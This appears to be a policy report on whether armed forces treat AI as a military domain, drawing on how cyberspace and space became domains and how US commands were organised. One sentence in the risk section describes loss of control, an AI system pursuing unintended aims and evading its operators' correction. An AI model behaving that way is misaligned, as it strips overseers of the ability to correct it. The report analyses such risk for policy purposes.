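# How military domain framing shapes institutional approaches to AI risk

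## What a military domain is, and whether AI is one

A military domain is a sphere of operations, such as the sea, for which a state organises, trains and equips forces. The United States and NATO recognise the same five: land, maritime, air, space and cyberspace. NATO recognised cyberspace in 2016 and space in 2019, according to Finabel (2024), a European centre for cooperation between armies.

Domain framing means treating a technology as a domain in speech, budgets or organisation, whether or not anyone has officially designated it one. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because armed forces are now deciding who commands and pays for AI-enabled forces, what stays secret and how much testing a system needs before use. An institution that treats AI as a domain, like the sea or the air, may answer those questions differently from one that treats it as a tool, like radios or spreadsheets.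 The histories of cyberspace and space offer the best chance to check this hypothesis.

### A list that came before its definition

In the Strategy Bridge article *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain*, US Air Force officer Michael Kreuzer traces the term "domain" to *Joint Vision 2020*, which the Pentagon published in 2000. Before that, military writers spoke of "dimensions". Nearly two decades later, the word "domain" still had no agreed meaning. In *Defining the 'Domain' in Multi-Domain*, Donnelly and Farley (2019) found that the main US manual on joint operations used it without defining it. They favoured Jeffrey Reilly's definition of a domain as a "critical macro manoeuvre space" that a force must be able to enter or control to carry out its mission. On that reading, outer space became a domain only with Sputnik in 1957, because no one could operate there before.

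In July 2022, NATO settled on a definition of an operational domain as "a specified sphere of capabilities and activities" that forces can apply in the space where they plan and act, as quoted in *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain* by two Swiss officers, Hofstetter and Jossen. The US Army's October 2022 field manual on operations defines a domain more strictly, as "a physically defined portion of an operational environment" that calls for "a unique set of warfighting capabilities and skills".

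NATO listed five domains about three years before it defined the term. Hofstetter and Jossen conclude from this that the list is a political consensus among governments that all had to agree to it. Individual countries depart from it. Spain and Poland have added a cognitive domain, meaning the contest over what people perceive and believe. Switzerland counts seven domains. France keeps the five, which it calls *milieux*, and adds two "fields", information and the electromagnetic spectrum, which differ from domains partly in having no command structures of their own.

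### What the status brings

The sea is the clearest example of a military domain. The US Army's manual defines the maritime domain as the oceans, seas, bays, estuaries, islands and coasts, with the airspace above them. People cannot fight there without ships, and they cannot garrison open water as they would a town, so control is usually temporary. These conditions have produced a separate body of doctrine. The manual lists five functions for the Navy: deterrence, operational access, sea control, power projection and maritime security. Sea control means being able to use a stretch of water while denying it to an enemy, an idea with no exact equivalent on land.

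The Navy then buys ships, submarines and aircraft to perform those functions. It also offers a career in which an officer can enter as a cadet, rise through commands at sea and face promotion boards made up largely of people who took the same route. In a war, the officer in overall charge of a campaign normally appoints one subordinate to run the fight at sea. In each budget round, some admirals have the job of arguing for more ships.

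The US Navy is more than two centuries older than *Joint Vision 2020*, so the label "domain" described an institution that already existed. Newer domains can receive the label while their institutions are still being built, which gives it more opportunity to influence them.

The Army's manual states that no service has total control of any one domain. The Army runs its own watercraft, for example, and the Navy flies aircraft.

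### Services and combatant commands

The United States divides military work between two kinds of organisation. A military service, such as the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force, recruits people, trains them and buys their equipment. A combatant command, led by a four-star officer, directs forces supplied by the services, either in a region such as the Middle East or for a function such as moving troops and supplies. The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 strengthened this division. Orders for operations go from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, bypassing the heads of the services.

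The Navy orders a destroyer from a shipyard, crews it and decides when it is fit to sail. Once the ship deploys to the Persian Gulf, US Central Command decides what it does there. Responsibility for space is split the same way. The Space Force trains and equips forces, while US Space Command directs operations in an area that begins 100 kilometres above sea level.

A service plans over decades and has to maintain the technology it buys, while a combatant commander wants a tool for a problem this year. Asking who owns military AI therefore means asking both who builds and tests the systems and who uses them. Congress has sometimes made this division less clear by giving a combatant command service-like authorities, meaning powers over buying, budgets or training that normally belong to a service.

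### Where AI stands

Neither the United States nor NATO has designated AI a domain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2016) listed air, land, maritime, space and cyberspace in a planning guide. The Army's 2022 manual lists the same five, as does NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's future concepts. European analysts writing about AI in the alliance treat it as a tool for use in every domain. For example, the International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) describes it as a means of coordinating effects "across all domains of warfare".

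An institution can also treat a technology as a domain without officially designating it one, by organising itself as if it had. There is considerable evidence of this from 2026. On January 9 the Pentagon issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum to its senior leaders and the heads of the combatant commands. According to Holland & Knight's summary for defence contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the memorandum calls for an "AI-first" force built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects", with more computing power and strong demands on the rest of the department to share data.

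In May, Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee about the office's work equipping organisations "from Special Operations to Combatant Commands" with AI tools (Stanley, 2026, *Science and Technology Posture Hearing*). Equipping the combatant commands is what the military services do. On September 30, the Pentagon announced a prospective commander, an Autonomous Warfare Command planned for October 2027.

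AI resembles a military domain only up to a point. The AI strategy of the Department of the Air Force (2026), which covers both the Air Force and the Space Force, gives its central data and AI office the job of gathering shared AI requirements and steering them through budgeting and purchasing, as an institution would for a field in its own right. But it leaves the integration of AI to "mission owners", the people who already run maintenance, logistics or intelligence, and warns against leaving AI to the IT department. In this respect AI differs from a domain such as air, which is not something that logistics officers integrate into their work.

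Loose use of the word "domain" is a third category, and much weaker evidence. The foreword to the Air Force strategy promises leadership "within the domain of artificial intelligence" and, a paragraph later, AI dominance "in the Air and Space domains". The first phrase uses "domain" to mean a field of activity, as in "the domain of cancer research", while the second uses it in its doctrinal sense. Anyone counting appearances of the word in official documents would mistakenly count the first phrase as domain framing.

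### The case against an AI domain

The main objection to calling AI a domain is that forces use AI inside every domain; it is not a place where they operate. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress set up, took this view in its 2021 final report. The report's chapter *AI and Warfare* predicts that advantage will come from working AI into every part of warfare, from undersea to outer space, along with cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and back-office work, rather than from any single weapon, technology or concept.

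Allen and Gilbert proposed a more formal test, with six criteria, in *Qualifying the Information Sphere as a Domain*, written when neither the Pentagon nor NATO had defined a domain. Hofstetter and Jossen accept all six and add a seventh, shown in the last row below. The verdicts on the sea and on AI are this report's own.

| Criterion | The sea | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operating there takes special capabilities | Yes | Partly: it takes data, computing power and specialists, but every service needs these |
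| No other domain wholly contains it | Yes | Doubtful: the US definition of cyberspace already covers computers, networks and the data on them |
| Both sides can be present in it | Yes | No: they meet in the air, at sea or on a network |
| One side can control it | Yes, for a time | Only in the sense of controlling chips, data or models |
| It can reinforce action in other domains | Yes | Yes |
| It allows lopsided attacks across domains | Yes | Yes |
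| Most of the action stays inside it | Largely | No |

The last row is the strongest objection to treating AI as a domain. Hofstetter and Jossen argue that planners divide war into domains to make it manageable, and that the division only helps if most of what happens in a domain affects other things in the same domain. They reject a cognitive domain on these grounds, because deceiving an enemy fleet has more to do with the rest of a naval campaign than with deceiving an army on land. The same reasoning applies to AI. Anyone planning an operation would group a program that detects submarines in sonar recordings with the sonar and the ships. The program has very little to do with one that predicts when trucks will need new brakes, even if the two share much of their mathematics.

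Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, go further and argue that the term is too broad for military debate. They sort military AI by what it does. Some systems support decisions by sifting intelligence or proposing targets. Others steer a weapon through the last stretch of flight after the link to its operator fails, steer it through a whole engagement, or control a swarm. Still others handle logistics, help to develop tactics or do paperwork. Each kind has its own faults. A central worry about systems that recommend targets is automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output. Wood and colleagues also question whether Clearview AI, which offered facial recognition to Ukraine, could lawfully collect its billions of images from the internet, and how reliable its matching is. A valid criticism of one system may be irrelevant to another, so they want critics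 and regulators to name the system they mean. They agree with the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to railroads or aircraft.

This argument is persuasive for specialised systems. It fits less well with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the same model may both summarise intelligence and draft supply plans, and a flaw in it can affect both tasks. That is a good reason to make someone responsible for the model wherever it is used, but not nearly enough reason to call AI a domain.

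### The reply from cyberspace

Cyberspace is a counterexample to part of this argument, because it is also man-made and pervasive. The US Army calls it a "manmade network of networks" that crosses and connects the other domains, and notes that it depends on equipment located in all of them. The Army lists it as a domain even though it fits awkwardly with the Army's own requirement that a domain be physically defined. AI therefore cannot be ruled out for being artificial or for being everywhere unless cyberspace is ruled out too.

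Kreuzer would accept that consequence. He argues that cyberspace never belonged on the list of domains, and was added because cyber operations needed money and attention and "domain" was the highest status the Pentagon could give. He would keep the four physical domains and class cyber operations with special operations, as a function that draws specialists from every service and has leadership of equal standing. The Pentagon has used similar reasoning to keep the electromagnetic spectrum off the list, arguing that it is inseparable from the existing domains. AI would fit easily into Kreuzer's category of functions.

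Cyberspace has at least something like territory, because an intruder can get into an enemy's network, stay there for months and lock others out. Nobody gets into AI in that way, since an attacker who steals or corrupts a model does so through a network, a supplier or a person. The comparison with cyberspace therefore shows that the category of military domain can be extended, but not that AI belongs in it.

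*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, avoids the difficulty by urging the Pentagon to recognise "decision-space", rather than AI itself, as a domain of war. Annett argues that AI lets a force filter information, rank its options and commit itself so fast that an opponent has fewer choices left, which makes the contest over choices a battleground. She expects formal recognition to focus doctrine and planning on the quality of decisions and the control of escalation, which would be a gain for safety. But she also observes that the emphasis on speed tends to make agreement on international norms a lower priority. Hofstetter and Jossen's objection applies to her proposal too, since the decisions are nearly always about ships, aircraft, troops or networks.

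Cyberspace became a recognized military domain despite conceptual objections, and such objections would not prevent governments from designating AI as one too. A government can also give a technology its own office, projects and commander without deciding whether to call it a domain.

### The risks, and the politics of calling something a threat

These choices affect four kinds of AI risk. In an accident, a system does something nobody intended, such as marking an ambulance as a target because it looks unlike anything in the training data. Misuse means deliberately using a working system to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. Loss of control means a system pursues aims its operators did not give it and evades their attempts to correct it. Racing happens when rivals who fear falling behind cut back on testing, which makes the other three risks more likely. Armed forces have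 long experience with weapons accidents and hostile opponents, but almost none with equipment that has its own aims.

Securitization theory is the standard account of how talk of danger changes what institutions may do. The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed it in the 1990s and set it out with Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone with standing, usually an official, declares that something people value faces a threat to its existence. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, it tolerates measures it would otherwise resist, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of normal procedure. Without that acceptance, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. Wæver was generally wary of the process and preferred issues to return to ordinary politics,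 where people can bargain over them.

Domain framing is related to securitization but doesn't require an emergency. Didier Bigo, a critic of early securitization theory, argued that much securitization happens through security professionals' routine work on databases, budgets and training courses, without any dramatic speech. A domain fits his account better than the early theory, because its arrangements are meant to be permanent and no one has to renew them when the alarm fades.

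Treating AI as a security threat does not by itself make it a military responsibility. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He described a grave threat and demanded exceptional measures, which is close to a textbook securitizing move, but the measures were civilian restrictions on developers.

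The other episode was a change of name. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had tried out the idea at the United Nations about a week earlier and then polled his followers on social media, where 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior". In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the official term covers exactly what federal law already defines as AI. Existing regulations and contracts keep the old wording, and the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to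 propose legislative language on a definition.

The White House justified the new term by the promise of the technology rather than by a threat, so the order is not securitization in Buzan and Wæver's sense. The order is a fair test of what a label can do alone. Giella found that agencies mostly complied, though some official pages used both terms. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that Stanley's old office at the Pentagon became the Super Intelligence Office in November, with a new logo and web address. Its mission stayed the same, and its programmes and requests for bids continued as before, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

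## How cyberspace became a domain

When President Trump renamed AI, one Pentagon office got a new logo but its work did not change. Much larger changes accompanied the relabelling of cyberspace. The Joint Chiefs of Staff listed cyberspace among the domains in 2004. Between then and 2018, the United States created a cyber command, opened a new career field in the Air Force and adopted a policy of operating inside foreign networks. Scholars and officers disagree about how much the label helped cause these changes and whether it ever described cyberspace well.

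### The Air Force's bid

The novelist William Gibson coined "cyberspace" in the early 1980s and later called the word "evocative and essentially meaningless". Jordan Branch's *What's in a Name?* (2020), a study of official documents since the 1980s, reports that civilian writers had largely dropped the word by the early 2000s, just as the US military took it up. In the 1990s the Pentagon had preferred "information warfare", which covered hacking, propaganda and the physical destruction of communications equipment. In *Joint Vision 2020* the Joint Chiefs called information a domain, but also a target, a weapon and a resource. Using so many labels made it hard to say what was new about information or who should be in charge of it.

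In mid-May 2004, General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, signed the first new military strategy in seven years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protect, Prevent, Prevail* (2004). In that document, the *National Military Strategy of the United States of America* (2004), the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that US forces must be able to operate "across the air, land, sea, space and cyberspace domains", but the sentence did not assign this task to any particular service.

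The Air Force took on cyberspace voluntarily. In December 2005 its civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, published a new mission statement under which airmen would "fly and fight in air, space, and cyberspace". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in the Third Domain* (2007) compares the move to the service's creation in 1982 of a space command, whose first commander explained that "space is a place". In autumn 2006 Wynne and Moseley announced a Cyber Command for the service to organise, train and equip forces for cyber war, and a provisional version started that November.

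Lani Kass, who directed the chief of staff's cyberspace task force, argued for moving quickly because attackers needed little money or skill and US forces had come to depend on networks that attackers could reach. An espionage ring code-named Titan Rain, which had spent several years stealing data from US government computers, supported her case. Kass also told the magazine that cyberspace was "a warfighting domain" rather than a mission or a technique. This distinction was useful to the Air Force because a domain, by analogy with the air, seems to need people who work on nothing else, whereas the Pentagon can assign a mission to any convenient organisation.

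### A definition that covered too much

In a 2006 strategy that they later declassified, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined cyberspace, rather than information, as a domain "characterized by the use of electronics and the electromagnetic spectrum" to handle data on networked systems. In a cover memo, General Peter Pace, by then the chairman, said the aim was "US military strategic superiority in the domain".

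*Refocusing Cyber Warfare Thought* (Butler, 2013) traces the emphasis on physics to advocates such as Daniel Kuehl of the National Defense University, who wanted cyberspace to rank with land, sea, air and space. Those four domains are parts of the physical world, so the advocates looked for a part to associate with cyberspace. They chose the electromagnetic spectrum, which runs from radio waves through visible light to gamma rays. This also gave cyberspace the standing of electronic warfare, the jamming and deception of radar and radio, which had already proved effective in combat.

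The resulting domain was enormous. Moseley joked that it ran "from DC to daylight", meaning from direct current to visible light. Under the definition, a soldier who jammed mobile phones to stop a remotely controlled bomb had carried out a cyber operation. Kass counted the telegraph as an early cyber weapon. General Ronald Keys, the head of Air Combat Command, said he didn't know whether electronic warfare was cyber warfare.

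The confusion became a practical problem in September 2007, when more than 65 specialists met at the US Air Force Academy to plan training. The organisers proposed a single career field for computer network operators and electronic warfare officers. According to Butler, participants asked why two such different jobs shared a training pipeline, and whether an airborne laser was now a cyber weapon because it also used the electromagnetic spectrum, but they got few answers. In a study for the Air Force's university, Convertino, DeMattei and Knierim criticised the same lack of clarity, which they thought left the service with an "unfocused foundation" for building forces and finding resources.

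In 2008 the deputy secretary of defense issued a narrower definition of cyberspace as an "interdependent network of information technology infrastructures" that included the internet, telecommunications networks, computers and the processors inside other machines. This definition excluded electronic warfare, and the Air Force filled its new career field mostly with communications staff. Anyone defining military AI could learn from the earlier definition. Advocates had broadened it to win status for their field, and as a result hackers and radar jammers nearly had to train at the same school.

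The Air Force's bid for leadership failed the same year. Its Cyber Command never became permanent, and the service downgraded it to a numbered air force under a new joint command.

### Lynn's announcement and the 2011 strategy

That joint command followed a serious breach. In 2008 someone plugged a flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the drive, and the code spread from a US Central Command network through classified and unclassified systems. William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, made the incident public in *Defending a New Domain* (2010), an article in Foreign Affairs. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010), a report from the Pentagon's news service, quotes him calling it a "wake-up call". Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command in June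 2009, and it started work in May 2010.

Lynn's article made the public case for what the Pentagon had done. He wrote that the department now officially counted cyberspace as a domain of warfare, as important to military operations as land, sea, air and space. He argued that the department needed a suitable organisation because the military had to defend cyberspace and operate within it. Much of his case concerned defence, and he expected deterrence to depend more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliating against them.

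Civilian officials objected at once. Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general who had run the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, recalled that the article surprised other US agencies as much as it did some foreign audiences. The agencies had reason to be surprised, because the United States had not settled who should protect its networks. In *Cyber Security without Cyber War*, O'Connell (2012) observed that the country "seems to have decided this question in favour of the military".

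The date when cyberspace formally became a domain is hard to establish. The Joint Chiefs used the word "domain" in 2004 and defined the domain in 2006, and the deputy secretary's office redefined it in 2008. In the summer of 2010, Lynn described formal recognition as having already happened. But that October, *Lynn: Cyberspace is the New Domain of Warfare* (Pellerin, 2010) reported him as saying that the Pentagon was "ready to add" cyberspace to the list of domains. In February 2011, according to *Pentagon Calls Cyberspace a New Domain for Warfare* (Enterprise Networking Planet, 2011), officials were still finishing the strategy that would formally recognise it.

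The Pentagon published its cyberspace strategy in July 2011. The strategy's first initiative was to treat cyberspace as an operational domain in order to "organize, train, and equip", the standard description of a military service's job. The designation gave every service work to do, and the Navy and the Coast Guard later issued cyber documents in the same vocabulary. In 2011 the Pentagon was still arguing that cyberspace should count as a domain. Branch notes that by the 2015 and 2018 versions, the drafters took that for granted and discussed only how to operate there.

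NATO adopted the same position in June 2016. Kreuzer's Strategy Bridge article describes this as extending an American planning assumption to all key US allies. NATO documents had drawn on US cyber concepts since at least 2014. Because the alliance owns few forces, its members had to do most of the organising, training and equipping.

### Branch's argument about metaphor

Branch thinks the words made some of this easier. He distinguishes obvious metaphors from "foundational metaphors", which are hidden in ordinary labels. When an official warns of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", listeners can see the comparison and dispute it. But anyone who describes an attack "in cyberspace" has compared computer networks to a place, probably without meaning to, and an opponent who uses the same word has already accepted the comparison.

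The word "cyberspace" alone could not have suggested a place where armed forces operate. Its best-known political use in the 1990s was in a manifesto that declared cyberspace independent of governments and imagined it as nothing like territory. "Domain" is vague, with meanings that range from mathematics to medieval landholding. The two words took on the military meaning once the Pentagon combined them and listed cyberspace beside land, sea, air and space. Branch checks this reading against the surrounding text of the documents, where he finds "terrain", "high ground", "borders" and "ungoverned frontier". The same vocabulary appears in a secret instruction on counterintelligence and in internal messages about disrupting the Islamic State online, so it was more than public relations.

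A spatial metaphor makes a policy look natural by drawing on what people already accept about places. Almost nobody objects to a navy patrolling the sea, even though it is full of merchant ships. If cyberspace is a place like the sea, a military presence there needs no special defence. In 2019 General Paul Nakasone, then the head of Cyber Command, used this comparison to argue for "defending forward", which means acting in foreign networks before an attack arrives. He wrote that naval forces do not defend the country by staying in port, and that the "same logic applies in cyberspace". Without the comparison, the policy is to break into computers in other countries, which sounds far more like aggression.

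Branch identifies two contests in which the metaphor helped one side. The first was between the Pentagon and civilian agencies. In 2011, two Department of Homeland Security officials answered Lynn in Wired magazine, proposing that people think of a "cyber-ecosystem" of technology, policy and law. They also called cyberspace "fundamentally a civilian space". By accepting the word "cyberspace", they made this objection easy to answer, because the sea and the air are also civilian spaces and armed forces fight in both.

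The second contest was inside the Pentagon, between the Air Force and officials who wanted a joint organisation, particularly in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. If cyberspace were simply a complicated new technology, the Air Force could plausibly argue that working in it was more like air operations than ground operations. Treating it as one of five distinct and equal domains weakened the case for putting it under a service that already had the air, which Branch argues favoured the joint command. The 2009 memo establishing Cyber Command referred to the need "to secure freedom of action in cyberspace", and the command's mission statement added the aim of denying adversaries the same freedom.

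Branch also compares how two departments responded to Russian interference in the 2016 election. Homeland Security, which had long described its work as protecting "critical infrastructure", concentrated on election equipment and reorganised its staff into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. At the Pentagon, the head of Strategic Command said in March 2018 that cyberspace needed to be seen as a warfighting domain and that the military needed authority to respond to threats there. On the day of that year's midterm elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian organisation that officials blamed for the interference. Branch points out that the Pentagon's definition of infrastructure protection lists measures such as redundancy, isolation and hardening. An attack on a Russian network would have been hard to justify under that definition.

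The vocabulary also had effects abroad. The two *Tallinn Manuals* on cyber operations adopted American definitions, but the international lawyers involved disagreed over whether cyberspace was an extension of a state's territory. A group of government experts at the United Nations avoided the problem by writing about "information and communication technologies". It agreed on reports in 2013 and 2015, but not in 2017. Branch suggests that the neutral wording may have helped. He also warns that talk of borders in cyberspace supports China's claim to control the internet within its borders.

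### How much the metaphor explains

Branch says that the metaphor changed the odds of the result but did not determine it. He shows convincingly that the vocabulary spread, that officials on several sides relied on it, and that civilian agencies saw it as a threat, though they had never seen "information warfare" as one. His comparison with Homeland Security is weaker. Homeland Security exists to protect civilian life at home, while the Defense Department exists to fight, so they would probably have responded differently to Russia whatever words they used. Branch accepts that their missions mattered as well.

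Branch's account of Cyber Command has a larger problem. Kass called cyberspace a warfighting domain to promote the Air Force's command, and her opponents used the same phrase to promote a joint one. Land, sea and air each have a service, so the parallel with them could just as well suggest a separate cyber service as a combatant command. Kreuzer attacks the label for that implication. Branch himself notes that advocates of the Space Force, which became a service in 2019, also used domain language. The label is compatible with at least three ways of organising the work, so something else must have helped the Pentagon choose.

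Expertise is an obvious possible explanation for the military's role. *National Cyber Doctrine* (2010), an article in a national security law journal, notes that Homeland Security was responsible for the government's civilian network addresses but "lacks the expertise and capacity of the DoD". O'Connell makes a similar point about the military's concentration of skills and legal authority. The NSA already had many of the country's best hackers at Fort Meade, and the Pentagon put Cyber Command's headquarters there and gave both organisations the same head. After the 2008 breach, the military would certainly have responded in some way, whatever cyberspace was called.

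Branch has a reasonable answer to part of this. A shortage of skill elsewhere explains why the military took the lead, but not why it built an organisation for combat. The Pentagon could have left the work to the NSA, which had people with the skills. But intelligence agencies prefer to stay hidden in a network, and an attack reveals their presence, so the NSA would have been unlikely to mount the offensive operations that Cyber Command now conducts. The domain label probably made a combat command easier to justify. It did not determine how aggressive the command would be, since the Pentagon used the same label for its fairly reactive 2011 strategy and the more aggressive one that replaced it in 2018.

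### Libicki's objection

Martin Libicki, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks the domain metaphor misdescribes how attacks work. In *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012), he mocks the idea of "one domain to rule them all" and calls it the wrong way to think about what armed forces can do with computers. Domain language suggests terrain that a force can seize and hold, but an intruder in a network has no such terrain.

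A computer is supposed to carry out only its owner's instructions, so an attacker can take control of it only by exploiting a flaw, such as a programming error or a badly chosen password. Libicki (2014), in *Why Cyber War Will Not and Should Not Have Its Grand Strategist*, concludes that cyber warfare "requires that the targets have made mistakes". The owner can close the attacker's route by correcting the mistake, whereas a general defending a valley can fortify the hill above it but cannot remove it.

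Most of the defences Libicki lists are mundane. Owners can disconnect a network, build its instructions into the hardware, or accept only updates that carry a trusted digital signature. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, got in because the Iranians had not understood what it could do to them. Libicki argues that they would otherwise have kept flash drives away from the machines. Radio jamming is different because anyone who communicates by radio over long distances is exposed to it, however careful they are.

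Butler, an Air Force major when he wrote, found the same mistake in his own service's doctrine. The doctrine included "offensive counter cyberspace", a concept plainly modelled on offensive counterair, which commonly means using aircraft to destroy an enemy's air power. But hackers do not fight other hackers in battle, and their skills and attack programs are nearly impossible to destroy from a distance. Each attack also reveals a vulnerability that the defenders can fix, so a side's defences can improve even while it is losing a cyber war. Butler concludes that a commander cannot win "cyberspace superiority" by campaigning for it, because it depends on peacetime preparation.

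The two views lead an institution to spend its effort differently. Officers who picture cyberspace as terrain will want forces that can manoeuvre on it, whereas Libicki's account directs attention to the people who write and maintain the software. Libicki also worries that if talented officers come to believe that grand strategic attacks on an enemy's society offer the best path to high command, they will move away from the more modest work of helping forces in battle. Strategic attacks, battlefield attacks and espionage all compete for the same secret software flaws.

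He makes another point that applies closely to AI. In 1999 the US military kept its limited cyber capability in US Space Command. Special Operations Command might have seemed the natural home, because a skilled individual hacker then looked rather like a commando. Within a dozen years, teams were building automated tools and that resemblance had gone. An armed force that gives a fast-changing technology a permanent home is assuming that the technology will keep its current form.

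In *Rethinking the Cyber Domain and Deterrence*, Denning (2015) disputes the claim that cyberspace is unusually easy for its owners to change. Engineers had been trying for years to move the internet to a new version of its basic addressing system, yet in May 2014 more than 96 percent of traffic to Google still used the old one. Many organisations were running the outdated Windows XP operating system. Operators of power and water systems put off security fixes for fear of breaking something, and the military often took five to ten years to buy new technology. Denning also rejects the contrast between natural and artificial domains, arguing that there would be no maritime domain without boats and that much of what an army fights over on land is roads, bridges and buildings.

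Denning is right that a removable flaw may not be removed, and one that stays unfixed for ten years is much like a permanent feature of the landscape for attackers. But her examples concern money, habit and the need to keep old equipment working. Institutions can do something about all three, so her examples support Libicki's view of where the effort should go. She also does not think that policy should treat things alike because they share a domain. She observes that nobody has a theory of "land deterrence" and recommends separate approaches for different kinds of cyber weapon.

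### An analogy that outgrew its use

Kreuzer, writing in 2021, goes further than Libicki and denies that cyberspace is a place at all. He calls the word a metaphor, like "the cloud", for the rapid sharing of information between computers. The metaphor made more sense in the 1990s, when the internet seemed a separate place that people visited, than it does now that aircraft, satellites and individual soldiers' equipment all depend on networks. He also notes that the Pentagon's dictionary defines the land, maritime, air and space domains as regions with boundaries, even if people dispute exactly where those boundaries lie, but defines cyberspace as a technology. Every new kind of networked device therefore alters the domain.

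He worries about the practical effects of calling cyberspace a domain. The label makes cyberspace seem to deserve its own service, which would treat something every other service needs as a separate pillar of defence. It also makes awkward questions look settled, such as how far armed forces should be responsible for defending private companies whose servers are abroad, and whether that work resembles espionage more than war. He would count something as a domain in the strict sense only if its physical characteristics call for their own doctrine, organisations and equipment.

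Kreuzer shows that cyberspace differs in kind from the other four domains, but he does not show that the Pentagon defended its networks worse because it ignored the difference. The separate service he feared also did not exist when he wrote, ten years after the 2011 strategy.

### What the label bought

The case for calling cyberspace a domain rests on what happened afterward. In the 1990s cyber work was spread among Air Force units, the NSA and a space command. *Ten Years In*, a 2020 collection edited by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues at the Naval War College, reports that in its first decade Cyber Command built seven component commands, created with the services and the Coast Guard, and a force of 133 teams. It had also become a full combatant command, and the Pentagon had revised its joint doctrine for cyber operations. Lynn wrote in *The Pentagon's Cyberstrategy, One Year Later*,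 published in Foreign Affairs, that military networks were better defended and that the Obama administration had committed half a billion dollars to advanced defensive technologies.

The domain label plausibly helped advocates of a new cyber organisation justify creating one. Ash Carter, a former defense secretary whom Branch cites, observed that the Pentagon's funding procedures make it hard to add a new task across many existing organisations, because each has older priorities and none has the new task as its main concern. A new organisation avoids this problem. Butler criticises doctrine but agrees that early efforts to win attention and resources for cyberspace "have borne fruit". He thought that by 2013 the comparisons with other domains had served their purpose and should be dropped.

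In *Making Strategic Sense of Cyber Power: Why the Sky Is Not Falling* (2013), the strategist Colin Gray treated cyberspace as a fifth domain but argued against alarm about it.

The growth of Cyber Command shows that cyber forces gained people, training and a mission after the designation, but not that the designation was necessary. Special operations forces have their own combatant command, although special operations has never been designated a domain.

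## Who commands: from cyber and space to autonomous warfare

Cyber forces took longer than special operations forces to get their own combatant command. The Pentagon began with temporary task forces, merged them into a subordinate command and later made that a full combatant command. It is now under pressure to create a separate cyber service.

At each stage, the people involved have a reason to ask for the next. A task force borrows its staff and can lose them, so its leaders want permanent posts. The head of a subordinate command has those posts but must go through a superior with other priorities, so wants direct access to the secretary of defense. A full combatant commander has that access but depends on the services for trained people. If those people arrive badly prepared, a separate service that trains people only for that domain looks like the obvious remedy. At every stage, advocates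 can use the domain label to argue that their domain should have no less than land, sea and air.

### Cyber Command's promotions

In the 2000s, US Strategic Command, best known for controlling nuclear forces, ran the military's cyber operations through two bodies, one that defended the Pentagon's networks and one that prepared attacks on foreign networks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026), Cyber Command absorbed both after its creation in 2009.

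Cyber Command started as a "sub-unified" command under Strategic Command. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors, explains that such a command is permanent and draws on several services, but takes its authority from a parent command. US Forces Korea, for example, falls under Indo-Pacific Command. The Pentagon uses sub-unified commands for missions that it considers central and lasting rather than experimental.

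In 2016 Congress authorised making Cyber Command a full combatant command, which it became in May 2018. Its teams reached full strength the same year, with around 6,200 people. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps still recruit and train those people, each with its own standards and promotion rules.

Cyber Command has shared a leader with the NSA since 2010, an arrangement that people in the Pentagon call the "dual hat". The new command needed the NSA's staff and equipment to get started. The Congressional Research Service notes that members of Congress have asked ever since whether to keep the two jobs together. The 2016 law barred the Pentagon from separating them until its leaders certified that doing so would not cause unacceptable harm to Cyber Command.

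### Space Command disappears and returns

Recognizing a domain does not automatically lead to a separate command for it. The Pentagon created US Space Command in 1985, merged it into Strategic Command in 2002, and re-created it in August 2019. The Joint Chiefs listed space as a domain in 2004, so for the next 15 years space had no combatant command of its own.

The Space Force followed in December 2019, as a separate service within the Department of the Air Force. For its first eight months General John Raymond led both the service and Space Command, so he was responsible for both supplying space forces and using them. Another general took over Space Command in August 2020, and different officers have held the two jobs since then, as the Goldwater–Nichols Act intended.

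### The campaign for a Cyber Force

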